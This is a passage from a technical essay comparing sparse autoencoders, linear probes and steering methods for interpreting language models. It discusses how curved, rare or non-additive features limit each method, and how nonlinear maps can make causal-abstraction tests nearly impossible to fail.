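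| Outcome | SAEs | Circuits | Probes and steering | "The model lacks this feature" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single directions suffice | A complete dictionary is possible | Each latent's effect can be traced separately | One vector per feature works | Possible once the dictionary is complete |
| Some features are curved | Describe the feature in fragments | Accurate but needlessly long | Probes work; a fixed steering vector works only locally | Requires a search for groups of latents |
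| Rare features never run out | Correct but never complete | Correct but with gaps | Work for any feature with labelled examples | Fails |
| Some features are not additive | Can miss a feature without any visible fault | Can omit interactions | Depend on the context | Fails |

### If single directions suffice

Circuits would be easiest to describe in this case, because a linear map acts on a sum one term at a time. If the activation is x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ and a neuron in the next layer has input weights w, the neuron receives x₁(w · d₁) from the first feature and x₂(w · d₂) from the second. A researcher can list these contributions and ignore the small ones.

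Steering would still have side effects because, in superposition, pushing along one feature's vector also slightly changes neighbouring features. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* that when researchers combine several edits, one edit may strengthen or cancel the effect of another.

The remaining problems would be cost and training, and training is a serious one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and found that the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. A dictionary that misses so many features can't show that a model lacks a particular feature, even if every feature in the model has its own direction.

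Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers compare SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks instead.

### SAEs against linear probes

In March 2025, Lewis Smith, the critic of the strong feature hypothesis, reported such a comparison with Rajamanoharan and other colleagues at Google DeepMind. They used Gemma 2 9B IT, a model tuned to follow instructions. They trained probes to recognise requests with harmful intent, then tested them on other datasets with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. The test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

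Probes that used only a few SAE latents did worse on the new datasets than an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream. The researchers had expected them to do better, because they would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new datasets. Probes on a single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could fit the training data, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the new datasets. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

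Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered performance by only 0.002 on new prompts from the training datasets, but by 0.048 on the other datasets. The part of the activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct therefore contained information the probes needed.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 113 classification tasks using Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B. It included conditions where latents seemed most likely to help, such as few training examples, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

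One study simulated a practitioner who tries several methods on validation data and keeps the best one for each task, so the test results could not influence the choice. Adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to five ordinary methods led this procedure to select an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered average test performance.

How often SAE probes won depended heavily on which probes they were compared with. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. SAE probes that combined information from every token won on 19.6% of the 60 datasets in that comparison, but this fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could combine tokens too.

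Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight SAE designs published in 2023 and 2024, including Matryoshka SAEs, and found no statistically significant improvement in the newer ones. But they acknowledge that even a dictionary of a model's true features might help a probe only mildly, so SAEs could lose such comparisons even if their latents were correct. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* still considers it reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version of SAEs, but distinguishes this from believing that current SAEs are great.

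### SAEs against simple steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, taken from descriptions of SAE latents, so the SAEs supposedly had a latent for each concept. A language model gave each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction, and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

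For steering, telling the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning its weights. For detection, the best methods included the difference between average activations with and without the concept. SAEs were not competitive at either task. ReFT-r1 was the only method that edits activations that could compete with prompting and finetuning at steering. Like SAEs, it gives each concept a single direction, but it learns that direction from labelled examples.

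Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench understated what SAEs can do because it relied on poorly labeled latents. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic, and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. They then removed latents that seemed to have little effect on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents worked about as well as LoRA (which finetunes a small set of added weights) did in AxBench. Prompting still worked better.

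When Jørgensen and Hansen sampled latents at random and used their original labels, they got scores close to those in AxBench, which supports their explanation. But they also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas by their account AxBench used one strength for all. They tested only topics for which they had already found a well-matched latent. Their results show that SAEs contain some good steering vectors, but they don't show that a researcher can expect to find one for any given concept.

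An earlier Google DeepMind test on GPT-2 XL also gave mixed results. A single latent for anger worked better than an existing steering vector for anger, but an SAE's reconstruction of a steering vector for weddings worked slightly worse than the original.

### What a loss to a linear probe shows

The near-perfect linear probe for harmful intent shows that one direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, even on new datasets. The SAE did worse, which shows that none of its latents matched that direction well and no small set of them could replace it.

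This could happen even if every feature had its own direction. Suppose "harmful intent" is a sum of 200 narrower features, such as mentions of explosives or stolen passwords, rather than a single feature. An ordinary linear probe can give weight to all 200, while a probe on 20 latents has to leave out at least 180.

Smith and colleagues consider several explanations, including one of this kind, and suspect a mixture of causes. The dictionary might lack important features or represent them poorly. It might also represent accidental patterns as clearly as real signs of harm, so a probe on a few latents could easily rely on the wrong ones.

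The steering comparisons don't test linearity either. Jørgensen and Hansen steer by setting latent i to a chosen activity α, rebuilding the activation, and adding back the part that the SAE could not reconstruct. The terms for all other latents cancel, which leaves

edited activation = h + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

This steers in a straight line along the latent's vector dᵢ. Adding the difference between two averages does the same along a different vector, so AxBench mostly compares ways of choosing a direction. Testing linearity itself requires comparing a linear method with a nonlinear one.

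### If some features are curved

An SAE could still reconstruct a curved feature, but a researcher would have to combine the latents that represent it to understand it. A circuit made from those latents would be correct but more complicated than necessary, a problem that Anthropic's researchers called a "complexity tax" in their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before claiming that a model has no representation of a quantity, a researcher would also have to check whether several latents each cover part of its range.

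Linear probes would mostly keep working, but steering in a straight line would move activations off the curve. On the weekday circle, for example, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre. Halfway along it, the activation points between Tuesday and Wednesday but has only 22% of its full strength. Steering around the circle instead would keep the activation at full strength.

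*The Shape of Beliefs* compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.2 1B. The model read long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and its predictions for the next number showed the mean and spread it had inferred. Moving the activation in a straight line from one mean to another widened the predicted spread as the mean changed. Moving it along the curve through the average activations for the means in between changed the predicted mean with little effect on the spread.

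The curved path therefore gave more precise control over one property. But the model was small, the task was numerical, and the researchers already knew what the curve represented. They acknowledge that continuous quantities are harder to identify in ordinary language.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) steers activations without requiring a known quantity. It uses kernel PCA, a version of principal component analysis that can follow curved patterns by comparing activations with a nonlinear similarity measure. The method moves every activation by the same amount in the kernel PCA coordinates, then maps the result back to activation space, where the size and direction of the change depend on where the activation started.

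The study found that the best steering vector differed across regions of activation space, so no single fixed vector works best everywhere. Curveball steering did better than linear steering in all but a few cases. One exception was steering towards corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. The study proposes a simple check for choosing between the two methods.

This is good evidence that one fixed vector is often not the best edit, but weaker evidence that features are curved. If a dataset mixes prompts about two topics and the relevant feature is a different direction in each, the best vector will vary by region even if both features are linear.

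### Dictionaries built from groups

Another response to curved features is to change the dictionary itself. Engels and colleagues' revised hypothesis describes an activation as a sum of low-dimensional features, and a dictionary could have the same form. Each group of latents would then have a short list of activities fᵢ, and the sparsity penalty would become

λ(‖f₁‖ + ‖f₂‖ + …)

which depends on the length of each list but not on its direction.

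This could help with the weekday circle, which the standard penalty favours dividing into separate days. If one group spans the plane, the length of its list is 1 for every day and every point between days, so dividing the circle would not lower the penalty.

But putting two unrelated features in one group instead of two also lowers the penalty, much as merging two latents does in a standard SAE. Features that often occur together could therefore end up in the same group. A researcher would need a further test, such as Engels and colleagues' separability index, to tell whether the group represents one feature or two.

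Group size matters too, because a group with as many dimensions as the activation could reconstruct any activation without explaining it. This reasoning assumes ideal features, so it shows what a group dictionary could avoid but not how much it would improve on a standard SAE in a real model. Bhalla and colleagues' alternative is to train an ordinary SAE and then group its latents by when they fire, which doesn't fix the dictionary's existing faults.

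### If rare features never run out

A dictionary can be correct about the features it contains even if it will never contain them all. In SAE steering, the researcher adds back the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't explain, so the edit doesn't delete features missing from the dictionary. If changing one latent has the predicted effect on the model's behaviour, that finding holds however many other features are missing. A circuit would likewise be correct but incomplete, with gaps wherever an effect passes through features outside the dictionary.

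Researchers already use incomplete dictionaries to find things they weren't looking for. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only their harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this difference before training the final probes. Without the SAE, they might not have noticed it, and their linear probes could have learned the same accidental pattern.

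Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. One latent separated human from AI-generated text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation and worked because the AI-generated texts ended in a full stop more often. Another latent fired on ungrammatical sentences and helped them find mislabeled sentences in a standard grammar dataset. They later found both problems with ordinary linear probes too, so the SAE was convenient but not necessary.

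Claims of absence are much weaker. Let p be the probability that the model has some feature, as estimated before anyone looks for it, and let r be the share of the model's features that the dictionary contains. If a search finds no matching latent, the probability that the model has the feature anyway is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

If p is 50%, the result depends on r as follows:

| Share of features in the dictionary | Chance that the model has the feature anyway |
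|---|---|
| 9%, as in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data | 48% |
| 60%, as for London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet | 29% |
| 99% | 1% |

With 9% coverage, failing to find a feature in the dictionary is almost no evidence that the model lacks it. The calculation assumes that the dictionary is equally likely to contain any feature, but dictionaries are more likely to lack rare ones. After a failed search, the chance that a rare feature exists is therefore higher than the table indicates.

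A model can represent information that no single latent captures. For example, a linear probe could reliably identify harmful intent, but no single latent could.

A latent's failure to fire is also weak evidence that a feature is inactive. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase. Someone who monitored only that latent would wrongly conclude that the French texts did not mention living rooms.

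A linear probe trained for one feature is a better test of whether that feature is absent, because it doesn't depend on the dictionary. But it requires labelled examples, and if it fails, the feature might still be present at that layer in a form a linear probe can't detect.

### If some features are not additive

In the first three cases, an SAE's failures show up as detectable signs, such as unexplained error or a series of narrow latents, but an SAE could miss a non-additive feature without any such sign.

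The onion code from small recurrent networks is a simple example. With two tokens, A and B, it represents each three-token sequence as a single number. An SAE can reconstruct all eight sequences perfectly with just two latents, one active only for positive numbers and the other only for negative numbers.

The positive latent fires for the four sequences that start with A, and the negative latent for the four that start with B. A researcher would correctly label them "starts with A" and "starts with B". But the network also stores the second and third tokens in each latent's exact activity, which for the positive latent ranges from 0.44 for ABB to 1.56 for AAA. The researcher would probably interpret these differences as intensity or confidence, and the reconstruction error, which is zero, would give them no reason to look further.

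Probes and steering would also become less reliable. Bartoszcze and colleagues warn that if features are not linear, changing one property could unintentionally change others. The risk is greater when features are not additive than when they are merely curved. If a feature's contribution depends on what else is present, a vector that works in one context could have a different effect in another, as one steering vector did after a conversation about chakras. A circuit would have to describe combinations of features, because no feature would have a fixed effect.

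*The Shape of Beliefs* reports a possible case. The researchers first varied the mean μ while keeping the spread fixed at σ₀, then varied the spread σ while keeping the mean fixed at μ₀. If the mean and spread made separate contributions, these two sets of activations would predict the activation for every other combination:

h(μ, σ) = h(μ, σ₀) + h(μ₀, σ) − h(μ₀, σ₀)

The prediction worked near the fixed values but became less accurate as the mean and spread both moved away from them. The two therefore do not combine by simple addition in this model.

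This counts as a breakdown only if the mean and spread are separate features. The model might instead represent the distribution as one two-dimensional feature, with the mean and spread as positions on a curved surface. That surface could have any shape and still add to the rest of the activation without interacting with it. The result rules out two additive features, but it can't distinguish two interacting features from one curved feature.

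### Why nonlinear methods need another constraint

If linear methods miss some features, researchers could use nonlinear ones, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can make a test of what a network computes almost impossible to fail.

Their argument concerns causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes as a common language for interpretability. A researcher suggests a simple algorithm for a task and tests whether the network's internal steps match it. The test runs the network on two inputs and copies the part of the activation thought to represent one of the algorithm's variables from the second run into the first. If the match is correct, the network's output should change as the algorithm's would if the same variable were swapped.

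A variable may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher first applies an invertible map φ to the activations, exchanges some of the resulting coordinates, and then reverses the map:

edited activation = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with some coordinates taken from φ(h′))

Here h is the activation for the first input and h′ is the activation for the second. In most studies, φ is linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, researchers can match any network to any algorithm that performs the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

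- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under the second assumption, every activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table. It can identify the input, calculate what the algorithm's variable should be, and select an activation that leads to the right output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

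Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. One of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. If the two people are Kristi and Juana and Kristi is the giver, the model should name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned.

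Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The linear map became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained, and its success roughly followed the model's accuracy.

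One reply is that the maps overfit. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or use it on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the learned map did poorly. Ordinary test data would not have revealed this, because the maps worked on unseen sentences with familiar names. A useful test must therefore include inputs that differ from the training data in some important way.

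Another reply is to keep φ linear, which makes false matches harder to produce but doesn't exclude them. Sutter and colleagues lean toward the linear representation hypothesis because the linear map's success closely matches the model's ability, but they say they can't justify this intuition formally. The linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may also have learned part of the task. Kutluozen and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover features from an untrained network.

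Researchers can also allow a specific nonlinear shape without allowing every nonlinear map. Kantamneni and Tegmark fixed the periods of their number helix before fitting it, and a helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect. Sutter and colleagues' result is therefore a weaker objection to the helix than to a map that could take any shape. Curveball steering is between these two cases because it doesn't specify a shape in advance. Testing it with shuffled labels or on an untrained copy of the model would help show how much of its advantage comes from its flexibility.

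If researchers have no reason to expect a linear feature or a particular curve, they can measure how accuracy changes as they allow more complex maps. Earlier debates about probes produced several ways to do this, but no agreement on how much complexity is too much. Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps where there is reason to think the features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.
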